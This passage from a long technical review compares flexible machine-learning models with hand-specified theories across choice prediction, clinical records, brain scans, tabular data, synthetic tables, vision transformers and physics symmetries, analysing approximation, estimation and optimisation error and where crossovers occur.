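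The saving in data is smaller than it appears, because the form of the model came from a large dataset. A psychologist with 1,000 problems could fit the mixture today but probably could not have invented it from those problems. However, Peterson and colleagues replicated their core findings on another 1,000 problems with new participants, so they are less likely to have fitted the form to quirks of the original sample.

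When adjusted to individual participants, the mixture had an average squared error of 0.058 on a person's remaining choices, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. The gain is modest, as expected if much of the variation in a single person's choices is irreducible.

A restricted family can also be harder to search. Reichman and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts an option if it has at least a certain number of relevant features. Each feature has a coefficient of 1 if it is relevant and 0 if not, so 30 features give about a billion sets of coefficients. No known method is guaranteed to find the best rule of this kind efficiently as the number of features grows. If the coefficients can be any real numbers, linear programming quickly finds a perfect fit whenever one exists. The simpler family has lower estimation error, but an analyst who cannot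 search it fully may lose some of that advantage to optimisation error.

### Online workers and laboratory students

All these errors depend on which population made the choices. The participants in Choices13k worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whereas the CPC15 data came from students in laboratories at two Israeli universities. Models trained on one group do not transfer well to the other. A network adapted to the laboratory data has a mean squared error of 0.0053 on new problems from the same source and 0.0277 on test problems from Choices13k. Networks trained on Choices13k are also much less accurate on laboratory choices than on online ones, even though their training data contain about a hundred times as many problems.

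Laboratory and online participants differ most clearly when one gamble dominates the other. In 95 per cent of such problems, participants chose the better gamble 84 to 100 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 62 to 97 per cent of the time online.

Extra noise in online workers' choices can account for much of this. Suppose that 27.6 per cent of online workers guess and the rest choose as the students do, but less consistently, with the log-odds of each choice reduced to 62 per cent of their laboratory value. Then only 76 per cent of online workers would choose a gamble that 95 per cent of students would choose. Adding this adjustment to the laboratory network reduces its error on the Choices13k training problems from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closes more than half of the gap between it and networks trained on Choices13k itself.

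The adjustment has only two parameters. Part of what looks like approximation error in a theory of choice may therefore come from not accounting for careless answers, which an expert could correct while increasing estimation error very little. Theories with parameters tuned to laboratory behaviour would be at a particular disadvantage on Choices13k. The mixture's fixed probability for dominated gambles may also describe inattentive workers better than decision-making in general. The second dataset of 1,000 problems does not settle this, because its participants were online too.

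Still, the remaining gap is too large for this kind of noise to explain everything the networks learned. Online choices may also be the right target for some purposes, since a model meant to predict the behaviour of online workers needs to include their guessing. But collecting data on more problems from the same workers reduces estimation error only for that population, and does not reduce the difference between them and the students.

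### Boosting a theory instead of replacing it

The comparisons between BEAST and an unconstrained network leave out a third option, giving the theory's predictions to a flexible model. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) tested this in an open competition called CPC18. Teams received 210 problems for training and had to predict choices in 60 new ones.

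The winner, now known as BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. The trees' inputs are a description of the problem, features based on BEAST's psychological mechanisms, and BEAST's own prediction. Bourgin, Peterson and other researchers behind Choices13k submitted it.

The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7. This gap was well within chance variation, so boosting added little that the test could detect on this sample. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth out of 20 with 15.2, significantly worse than the winner.

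The choice of theory mattered a great deal. Plonsky and colleagues compared several on 48 held-out problems without feedback or hidden probabilities, the kind that classical theories were meant for. BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100, and a version of cumulative prospect theory with random error had 0.0198. Both figures include the noise in the observed proportions, so the ratio of their excess errors, with that noise subtracted, must be greater than two. If a network's excess error fell as 1/n and the theories' own estimation errors were negligible, the network would need more than twice as many problems to overtake BEAST as to overtake cumulative prospect theory.

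BEAST-GB's predictions in the competition had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST, so the trees made fairly small corrections. A network that starts from the raw gambles has to learn the whole relationship between gambles and choices. But the trees can depart from BEAST wherever the data justify it, so BEAST's approximation error does not permanently limit the hybrid's accuracy.

This suggests that the hybrid could keep its advantage on large samples. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that it does: on two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than both networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted behaviour in new experimental contexts better than direct generalisation from the observed choices did, which matters given the poor transfer between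 laboratory and online data.

BEAST by itself performed worse than the network, but its predictions were still useful as an input. This contradicts a simple reading of the Choices13k curves, that theory stops being useful once there is enough data. Pretraining a network on choices simulated by BEAST is another way to use the theory.

### Games between two players

Gambles have fixed odds, but in a game the outcome depends on another person's choice. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, a participant chose between rows A and B while an opponent chose between columns C and D. The games came from 1,208 payoff tables, each seen from both players' sides.

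In one game, the participant chose A or B and the opponent chose C or D. If the participant chose A, the participant got 17 points and the opponent 20 when the opponent chose C, and the participant got 30 and the opponent 7 when the opponent chose D. If the participant chose B, the participant got 34 points when the opponent chose C and 15 when the opponent chose D, and the opponent got 2 either way.

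Several theories describe how people might reason here. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Level-k theory assumes less sophisticated reasoning. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, which makes A worth 23.5 points and B worth 24.5. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would choose C because it is worth 11 points on average and D only 4.5. Against C, B is worth 34 points and A 17. Quantal response adds noise through the logit formula, so people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The theories in the study also allow for risk aversion.

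Zhu and colleagues scored these theories by completeness, which Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, defines as

(baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline gives each option an equal chance, and an unconstrained network stands in for the best achievable predictor. The Nash equilibrium had a completeness of 22 per cent. A level-1 model with noise and risk aversion reached 82 per cent, and the best version shown that used the same parameters for every game reached 86 per cent. Completeness rose to 97 per cent when networks set the level of reasoning, the noise and the beliefs about the opponent's noise separately for each game.

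The network gets 100 per cent by construction, so its score doesn't measure its own excess error. That error can be estimated from figures in an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). The equal-chance baseline had a mean squared error of 0.0875. For any observed proportion f, f(1 − f) equals 0.25 − (f − 0.5)², so the average of f(1 − f) over the games was 0.25 − 0.0875 = 0.1625. Each game had about 38.7 decisions from different people. Sampling noise in the observed proportions therefore accounts for an error of roughly 0.1625/(38.7 − 1), or 0.0043, which no model could remove.

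| Model | Mean squared error | Estimated excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Level-2 theory with fixed parameters | 0.0182 | 0.0139 |
| Theory with networks setting its parameters | 0.0096 | 0.0053 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.0073 | 0.0030 |

More than half of the network's error was therefore irreducible. The fixed theory had between four and five times the network's excess error, so the gap is wider than it looks from the figures of 86 and 100 per cent. Even the 97 per cent model had nearly twice the network's excess error. Its parameters vary from game to game, so it is no longer a hand-specified model with a few fixed numbers. Much of its improvement comes from allowing for games in which people find it harder to work out their best response.

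The network had three hidden layers of 300 units, or about 184,000 weights. Zhu and colleagues trained it on roughly 1,900 games, plus versions of each with the rows or columns swapped, and stopped training when the validation error rose. Although heavily overparameterised, it outperformed three- and four-parameter theories on a sample well below 10,000 games. But the games had only eight inputs, and the training data contained about 75,000 individual decisions. The study has no learning curves, so the network could have started to outperform the theories at any sample size below 1,900 games.

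The theories with network-set parameters also outperformed those with fixed parameters on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. Both experiments were online and used the same method to generate games, so they provide little evidence about whether this advantage would transfer to a laboratory or to other kinds of game.

### Networks or flexible models in general

On large and varied sets of problems, flexible models predict people's choices better than theories with a few fixed parameters. The evidence for networks over other flexible models is weaker and comes mainly from tests where every method starts from raw inputs, as in the Choices13k comparison with random forests, nearest neighbours and support vector machines. Boosting does better than networks on large datasets too when it is given predictions from a good theory. The matrix-game study compares networks only with theories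 and hybrids of the two, so boosted trees might have done as well there. Boosting also outperformed networks in the travel benchmark at every sample size.

A large sample does not always reveal much misspecification. Liang lists several settings in which economic models predict almost as accurately as flexible machine learning, including how much people will pay for lotteries with two or three outcomes, choices between risky options with two or three equally likely states, and average cooperation in repeated games. Liang notes that more data could still give machine learning an advantage, but if the theory's approximation error is tiny, that advantage will be too small to matter for most purposes.

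These settings cover a narrower range of problems than Choices13k, which probably helps the theories. A formula with one or two parameters can describe behaviour well across similar lotteries but fail when losses, many outcomes and dominated gambles all appear in the same dataset. Approximation error depends on which problems the analyst averages over, so a wide range of problems favours flexible models, apart from any advantage they gain from more data.

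*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) separates the two effects on a much larger scale. Oh and Gobet adapted 14 language models to 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. For the largest model, successive doublings of the training data, from a sixteenth of the dataset to all of it, reduced the loss on new participants by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so the last doubling raised that probability by about 0.8 per cent. Every subset included all 160 experiments, and Oh and Gobet conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little.

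Behaviour in new experiments was much harder to predict than the behaviour of new participants in familiar ones. The losses of eight closely comparable models differed by only 0.028 on new participants, but by 0.244 on 18 unfamiliar experiments, where larger models did clearly better. Collecting millions more choices in the same 160 experiments would do little to improve predictions for a new kind of task, because the relevant sample size is closer to the number of experiments, 160, than to the number of choices, 10.7 million.

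## Comparisons on medical records, brain scans and tables

When a clinical model predicts a rare outcome, the number of patients is a misleading measure of sample size. A thousand records that include only 20 deaths contain little information about who dies. Clinical researchers therefore often count events per variable, the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of predictors. With 20 deaths and ten predictors, there are two events per variable.

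### Events per variable in clinical prediction

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, used this measure to compare logistic regression with networks and three other methods. They started with 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury, and copied each patient 6 to 20 times to make large artificial datasets. They fitted each method to a whole dataset and used its predicted probabilities to generate new outcomes, so each method in turn supplied the true probabilities. They then refitted all five methods to samples of increasing size.

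Van der Ploeg and colleagues scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They judged how much data each method needed by its optimism, the AUC on the training sample minus the AUC on other patients. Logistic regression generally stabilized at 20 to 50 events per variable. Networks, random forests and support vector machines still had high optimism above 200 events per variable, and they conclude that these methods may need more than ten times as many events as logistic regression.

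The brain-injury data have ten predictors and a death rate of 22 per cent, so 50 events per variable requires about 2,200 patients, and 500 events per variable requires about 22,000. The data on minor head injuries have 12 predictors and an event rate of 7.6 per cent, so the figures are about 7,900 and 79,000. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* warns that events per variable alone do not determine how many patients are needed, and newer sample-size tools take other quantities into account.

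These thresholds are not crossover sample sizes, because a flexible model can fit its training sample very closely, and so have high optimism, while still predicting well for new patients. The random forests had high optimism, but their AUC on new patients was similar to that of logistic regression. The table gives the AUC on new patients after training on the largest samples, which had about 9,000 to 13,000 records.

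| True model and dataset | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is logistic: head and neck cancer | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Truth is logistic: brain injury | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Truth is logistic: minor head injury | 0.786 | 0.758 |
| Truth is a network: head and neck cancer | 0.802 | 0.804 |
| Truth is a network: brain injury | 0.762 | 0.802 |
| Truth is a network: minor head injury | 0.782 | 0.791 |

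In the top three rows, logistic regression has the right form and the network does worse by up to 0.028, mainly because of estimation and optimisation error. In the bottom three, logistic regression has the wrong form, but this substantially worsens its performance only in the brain-injury data. The crossover therefore varies widely between datasets, even for the same two methods.

In the study by van der Ploeg and colleagues, copies of the same patient could appear in both the training and the validation data, which helps methods that can memorise patients. But the study mostly used default settings, which probably hurt the networks.

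Real studies give similar results. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Flawed validation can produce such a lead, as leakage did in the travel studies. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight events per predictor, too few even for logistic regression by van der Ploeg's standard. The review is good evidence that logistic regression is hard to beat on small clinical samples, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

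### The dispute over brain scans

Networks might be expected to do well on brain scans, because a scan contains millions of measurements and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them matter. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, using scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained linear models, kernel methods and networks on scans from 100 to 8,000 people to predict which of ten age and sex groups a person belonged to. For comparison, they did the same with images of handwritten digits and of clothing, each with ten classes.

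Kernel methods began to outperform linear models at about 1,000 images of digits and about 4,000 images of clothing. Convolutional networks did better still. On the brain data, the models performed similarly at every sample size. With 164 measurements of brain regions and 8,000 people, the best kernel method was right 37.6 per cent of the time and the worst linear model 38.3 per cent. Networks trained on single slices of the scans did no better than logistic regression.

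The linear models were also still improving. Logistic regression gained 5.8 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 people and another 5.0 between 1,000 and 8,000. Its estimation error was therefore still substantial, and a network's lower approximation error might appear only with more data. In *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, however, accuracy levelled off at about 2,000 participants.

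In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) replied that Schulz and colleagues had mostly given the networks ready-made features or partial scans, which kept them from learning their own features. They trained convolutional networks on three-dimensional maps of the whole brain. With 100 people, there was no substantial difference between the networks and the standard methods, but the networks were significantly ahead at every sample size from 2,000 upwards. With 10,000 people, the networks put 58.2 per cent in the right age and sex group, against 51.2 per cent for the best standard method.

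Schulz and colleagues had also tried a three-dimensional network, which tied with a linear model at predicting age. Both had an R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.61. Abrol and colleagues traced the tie to a bug that swapped the true and predicted ages, so the code divided the network's squared error by the variance of the predictions instead of the variance of the true ages. Predictions usually vary less than the true ages, so this lowers the score. If the predictions were well calibrated, a reported 0.61 corresponds to a correct value of about 0.72. The bug did not affect the other curves.

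In the reply, however, the networks received maps of about two million points, while the standard methods received a reduction of each map to 784 numbers. Some of the 7-point gap may come from the information lost in that reduction. When Abrol and colleagues gave the standard methods the features that a network had learned, those methods did as well as the network. The network's advantage therefore lay in finding good features rather than in how it used them, but a linear model trained on the full maps might also have closed part of the gap.

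The choice of inputs can matter a lot when predicting sex from brain scans. In *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, a small convolutional network beat a penalised linear model at every sample size, by 90.7 to 83.0 per cent with 100 scans and 99.5 to 88.4 per cent with 9,841. The linear model's curve had nearly flattened, but most of its apparent approximation error was probably due to information missing from its inputs, which were only summary measurements of brain regions. Schulz and colleagues used 1,024 components of the whole scan instead, and their linear model reached 98.0 per cent with 8,000 people.

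### How noise hides nonlinear structure

Schulz and colleagues suspected that noise explained why different methods had similar learning curves on brain scans. They reduced each digit image to eight numbers, added random noise to those numbers and measured the learning curves again. As the noise increased, the kernel methods lost their advantage. At the highest noise level, the curves looked like those for brain scans, with no gap between methods and no sign of levelling off.

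Noise in the inputs blurs curved relationships more than straight ones. Suppose an outcome depends on a normally distributed brain measurement. The straight-line part of the effect has variance 1, the squared part has variance 0.2, and unrelated noise has variance 1. Let r be the scanner's reliability, the share of the recorded variation that is real. The predictable variance then falls from 1 to r for the straight-line part and from 0.2 to 0.2r² for the squared part. The lost variance becomes irreducible error.

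The table applies the crossover formula from the journey example, with the same difference of 1,980 parameters between the two models.

| Reliability | Linear model's approximation error | Irreducible error | Crossover sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 1.65 | 65,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 1.99 | 493,000 |

With 10,000 scans, a researcher would barely detect the flexible model's advantage if the scanner were perfect, and would miss it entirely at a reliability of 0.5, even though the underlying biological relationship is still curved. At a reliability of 0.2, even unlimited scans would let the flexible model cut total error by only 0.4 per cent, so the curve would hardly be worth finding with that scanner.

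Better measurements can improve predictions when adding more people no longer does. In *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction*, adding people eventually stopped improving predictions of cognition and sex when each person's scan was short, and the best results required both many people and long scans.

### Networks and boosted trees on tables

Most business and medical data come as tables with a row for each case. *TabArena (2025)* compares methods on small and medium-sized tables, and its organisers update it as new models appear. They chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 models on them, in about 25 million runs. Recent networks such as TabM and RealMLP matched or outperformed gradient-boosted trees, and so did pretrained networks for small tables, which include TabPFN. Boosting's lead over networks in the travel benchmark may therefore be partly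 due to the weaker networks available at the time.

This ranking alone does not show whether, or at what table size, one kind of model overtakes the other. *Position (2026)*, a paper on claims of record performance, describes how the official leaderboard combines results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model's rating depends on how often it beats others, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the time. If networks won 30 per cent of comparisons on small tables and 70 per cent on an equal number of large ones, they would have the same overall rating as their rivals. Showing this change would require separate ratings for different numbers of rows. Ratings based on wins also ignore the size of each win.

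TabArena found that a model performs at its best only when several differently tuned versions of it are averaged. This averaging reduces estimation error, so TabArena's results are a poor guide to how a single network with default settings would compare with boosted trees.

### Artificial tables

Hospitals that cannot share patient records sometimes generate artificial ones instead. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) compared three deep generators with four simple ones on eight public datasets, using 200 to 20,000 real rows. Shrivastava registered the predictions and analyses for the October 2026 study before the main runs. The score was the AUC of standard classifiers trained on the artificial rows and tested on real ones.

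The best simple method beat every deep generator on 62 per cent of datasets at the three smallest sizes, and on every dataset at sizes of 2,000 rows or more. Shrivastava had expected the simple methods' advantage to be largest on the smallest samples. The comparison tested only generation, and a network that generates poor artificial patients might still predict real patients' outcomes well.

The winner was almost always a version of SMOTE, which creates a new row by picking a point between a real row and one of its close neighbours. Unlike a hand-specified model, SMOTE has no fixed form. As the sample grows, the neighbours get closer and the new rows match the data better, so its error can keep falling along with the network's. The Gaussian copula is closer to a hand-specified model, because it describes the data by the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. The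 table shows the scores on a well-known census dataset, with CTGAN as the deep generator.

| Training rows | Gaussian copula | CTGAN | SMOTE | Real rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.822 | 0.855 |
| 500 | 0.720 | 0.661 | 0.863 | 0.879 |
| 1,000 | 0.740 | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| 10,000 | 0.792 | 0.878 | 0.898 | 0.909 |

CTGAN overtakes the copula between 500 and 1,000 rows but never matches SMOTE, which leaves little room for improvement. The other datasets are similar. CTGAN is behind the copula on all eight at 200 and 500 rows, but on six it moves ahead by 5,000 rows and stays ahead. So the familiar crossover occurs in this study, but only against the copula, which has a fixed form.

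SMOTE succeeded but protected privacy less well than TVAE, another of the deep generators. An attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data had an AUC of 0.740 against SMOTE and 0.530 against TVAE. The networks may also have performed worse because their training times were fixed. Shrivastava tuned other settings in 20 trials for each combination of dataset, size and method.

### The zeta law

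Thompson (2026), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, proposes a general account of crossovers in biomedical data and calls it the zeta law. It starts with a linear classifier that separates patients from healthy people. One can rewrite their measurements as modes, which are patterns of measurements that vary together, ordered from the most variable to the least. If the disease shifts the average of mode k by α_k, and the variance of that mode is λ_k, then the squared distance between the two groups is

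D² = Σ α_k²/λ_k

For normally distributed data, the AUC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Thompson assumes that mode k contributes an amount proportional to k^(−β), and that N observations make only the first K modes usable. Sampling error in the covariances is of order 1/√N, and Thompson counts a mode as usable when this error is smaller than the gap between its variance and that of the next mode. If the variance of mode k, λ_k, falls as k^(−γ), the gaps shrink as k^(−(γ+1)), so K grows as N^(1/(2(γ+1))). With γ = 1, 10,000 observations give 10 modes and 100,000 give 18. The law is named after the Riemann zeta function, which the sum of k^(−β) over these modes approaches as K grows when β is above 1.

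The idea resembles Zhao and Ren's model of common and rare features. Thompson adds that a good network makes β larger by concentrating the signal in a few modes, and that richer models outperform simpler ones once there is enough data to estimate their modes.

Thompson's own calculations conflict with the claim that a larger β helps. With 10,000 observations, the AUC is 0.943 when β is 0.5 but only 0.811 when β is 2. This is because the first mode contributes the same amount in both cases, so the slower decay at β = 0.5 produces a larger total signal. The claim holds if the total is fixed instead. If two diseases have equal total signal over 1,000 modes, the first 10 modes contain about 94 per cent of it when β is 2 and about 8 per cent when β is 0.5. Whether a network keeps the total fixed is an empirical question.

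The predicted crossover does not follow from the formula either. If two models can use the same number of modes, each extra mode adds proportionally less to the model with the larger β, so that model can never overtake the other. The reverse can happen. For example, if the simple model's sum is 2·Σk^(−2) and the richer model's is Σk^(−0.5), the richer one moves ahead at the fifth mode, or about 600 observations when γ is 1. It moves ahead because its signal is more spread out, which is the opposite of what Thompson says a good network achieves. To produce a crossover in the predicted direction, the formula would need an additional term for the data it takes to train the network.

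The rule for counting modes is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, K grows as N^(1/β), which for β = 2 gives 100 modes at 10,000 observations instead of 10. A classifier also does not need to tell modes apart to use them. If 20 independent measurements had equal variances, the gaps would be zero and no mode would qualify, yet a linear classifier would work well with 10,000 people. Thompson presents no data and leaves the tests to future work, so the law is still a hypothesis and not yet a way to choose a sample size. Researchers could test it by measuring β and γ on part of a dataset and checking whether the law predicts the AUC on the rest of the learning curve.

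### When size, tuning and type of problem change together

The largest recent comparison of methods on brain scans is hard to interpret because its small and large samples involve different tasks. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 80,000 participants. Four tasks had between 82 and 1,874 training cases: diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and detecting a tumour mutation. A linear model of 178 anatomical measurements did about as well as the networks on all four. When the task was to predict age from 62,890 scans, pretrained networks had an average error one to two years lower than the linear model's.

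Yu and colleagues conjecture that the networks did not perform best at diagnosis because the samples were small. But age may also depend on the scan in a more complicated way than disease does. Training the same models on 1,500 of the age scans would help separate the two explanations. *GenFAR (2026)* varies the sample size within each task. On four tasks, a network trained directly on scans was ahead of pretrained features with all the data but fell behind them as the sample shrank.

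The linear model clearly beat a convolutional network trained from scratch at predicting age, even with 62,890 scans, although Abrol and colleagues had found the reverse with 10,000. Training choices are a plausible reason for the disagreement. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2025), in *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis*, trained three networks on 34,918 people with the same learning rate and batch size. The simplest predicted age with an average error of 2.66 years. A larger one, DenseNet, had an error of 6.31 years, and its predictions barely correlated with true age (0.02). The same design classified sex almost perfectly from the same scans, so it could evidently extract information from them. Its failure on age looks like optimisation error, and a different learning rate might have fixed it. If so, it would be wrong to blame the failure on having too little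 data for a network of that capacity.

Each method's share of wins also depends on which datasets are chosen. TabArena's organisers kept about one in twenty candidate datasets, aiming for representative tasks. Researchers can keep the task constant by drawing smaller and smaller samples from one large dataset, but the result may not apply to datasets that were small to begin with. Shrivastava checked this on four clinical datasets with 179 to 460 training rows. The rankings of the seven generators on these datasets agreed only moderately with those on subsamples of the large datasets, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.57 to 0.64. Deep generators came first on two of the four and tied for first on a third, but their leads were smaller than the variation between random seeds, so part of the disagreement may be chance.

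## Built-in structure and pretraining as substitutes for data

A hospital with 300 patients or a psychologist with 90 choice problems may never collect enough data for a flexible model. The analyst can still reduce the model's estimation error by restricting its form in advance or by training it on other data first.

Suppose half of the flexible journey model's 2,000 parameters describe trips into the city and the other half describe the same trips in the opposite direction. If direction makes no difference to journey time, the agency can use one set of 1,000 parameters for both. This halves the estimation error and adds no approximation error, so the crossover with the hand-specified model falls from 49,500 journeys to 24,500. But if direction matters a little, sharing parameters adds an approximation error of, say, 0.01 at every sample size.

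| Journeys | No constraint | True constraint | Slightly false constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

With fewer than 100,000 journeys, the constraint is still worth imposing even though it is false. The same may be true of the alternative-specific network for travel choice, which did better on a few thousand answers although its assumption is probably not quite true. An analyst who is unsure can penalise differences between the two directions instead of forbidding them. Pretraining similarly gives a network a starting point that later data can move it away from.

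### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) removes most of this structure. Its vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from the training images which patches are neighbours.

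They pretrained transformers of different sizes on three collections of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet photographs. The table gives the accuracy of two of the transformers.

| Pretraining images | 86 million weights | 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

Convolutional networks did better than both transformers after pretraining on 1.3 million images, but transformers did better after pretraining on the larger collections. With more data, the larger transformer also overtook the smaller one, as one would expect if the larger one had lower approximation error and higher estimation error.

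The three collections differ in more than size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also drew random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from the largest. They compared a small transformer with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that runs at about the same speed. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. They used the same settings for every subset, with early stopping but no extra regularisation on the small ones, so the transformer probably needed more images than necessary to overtake ResNet-50.

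With enough images, the transformer learned some of the structure that its design left out. It learns a code for each patch's position, and after training, neighbouring patches had similar codes. In a test with five labelled examples per class, accuracy was 61.4 per cent without position codes and 64.2 per cent when the patches were numbered in order. Using each patch's row and column instead was no more accurate (64.0 per cent).

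ResNet-50 levelled off early, but this doesn't show that convolution itself imposes a high error floor. After pretraining on the largest collection, the largest convolutional network in the comparison reached 87.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.5 per cent for ResNet-50. Transformers had a clearer advantage in computation, since they needed only a quarter to a half as much to reach the same accuracy. Adding convolutional layers in front of a transformer helped when computation was limited, but at the largest budget at which Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested both designs, each scored 87.1 per cent.

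Better training methods soon reduced the need for tens of millions of images. Later in 2020 Touvron and colleagues, in *Training data-efficient image transformers*, trained the 86-million-weight design on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone. They used stronger regularisation and much more data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, distorted and mixed versions of the images). Accuracy rose from 77.9 to 83.1 per cent, close to what Dosovitskiy and colleagues had achieved by pretraining on 14 million images. Also training the transformer to imitate a convolutional network's predictions raised accuracy to 84.5 per cent. Augmentation and imitation both introduce assumptions about images through the training data instead of the architecture. Newer training methods improved convolutional networks too, so the crossover of 2020 depended on how people trained the two designs at the time as well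 as on the designs themselves.

### Exact symmetries in physics

The assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of photographs, but many symmetries in physics are exact. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its outputs are guaranteed to change in the same way when the molecule rotates. Building in an exact symmetry shouldn't add approximation error, but it might become unnecessary once there is enough data to learn the symmetry.

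*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulations of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. It compared an ordinary transformer with a similar one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict them at a third.

For a fixed amount of computing, the equivariant transformer did better than the ordinary transformer at every dataset size, and its lead was largest on small datasets. Brehmer and colleagues closed the gap on small datasets with data augmentation, rotating and shifting the scenes at random on each pass, but the ordinary transformer needed thousands of passes through the data to catch up.

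When data was practically unlimited and each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, but the equivariant transformer still had about half the loss of the ordinary transformer at every level of computing. The ordinary transformer's loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.268, so halving it would take about 13 times as much computing. These comparisons are based on theoretical operation counts. Actual training times for the same number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant software was less efficient, so the practical advantage could be much smaller.

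In this experiment, the benefit of symmetry stayed roughly constant as computing increased, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that it grew. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. When the amount of data limited performance, the loss fell as a power of that amount, and the exponent depended on the architecture.

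| Geometry built into the network | Exponent | Data needed for a tenfold cut in loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 1,700 times as much |
| Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 370 times |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 100 times |
| Higher-order geometric quantities | 0.75 | 22 times |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that researchers should not rely on a network to learn symmetry, especially at large scale. But the last three networks in the table all obey rotational symmetry, and their exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75, so most of the improvement comes from how richly a network can describe geometry once it obeys the symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues isolate the effect of symmetry better because their two transformers are otherwise alike.

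A calculation by Zhao and Ren also suggests that symmetry alone cannot explain such large differences. Ignoring a molecule's position and orientation removes six dimensions from the problem, so a molecule of 20 atoms has 54 coordinates instead of 60. The exponent that links approximation error to network size should then rise by 6/54, or 11 per cent, but in the experiments by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, the exponent for network size rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

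*Position: The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) describes a well-known force-field result in which NequIP, an equivariant network, matched or exceeded the accuracy of an earlier model for water and ice with 133 training configurations instead of 133,500. The paper cautions that this is a best case for a single system and that the two architectures differ in other ways. It also describes a more controlled comparison in which the baseline already respects rotation, so the improvement comes from carrying geometric information through the network's internal layers.

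Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried two ways of teaching symmetry to the unconstrained network. Penalising violations of symmetry slightly improved the data exponent, but took six times as much computing per example and did not make loss fall faster with computing. The second method was to rotate the molecules at random, which they tested by training on only one per cent of the molecules for 100 passes. Without the rotations, the network eventually overfitted. With them, its loss fell at the same rate as with fresh data, but it lagged further behind the best equivariant network as computing increased.

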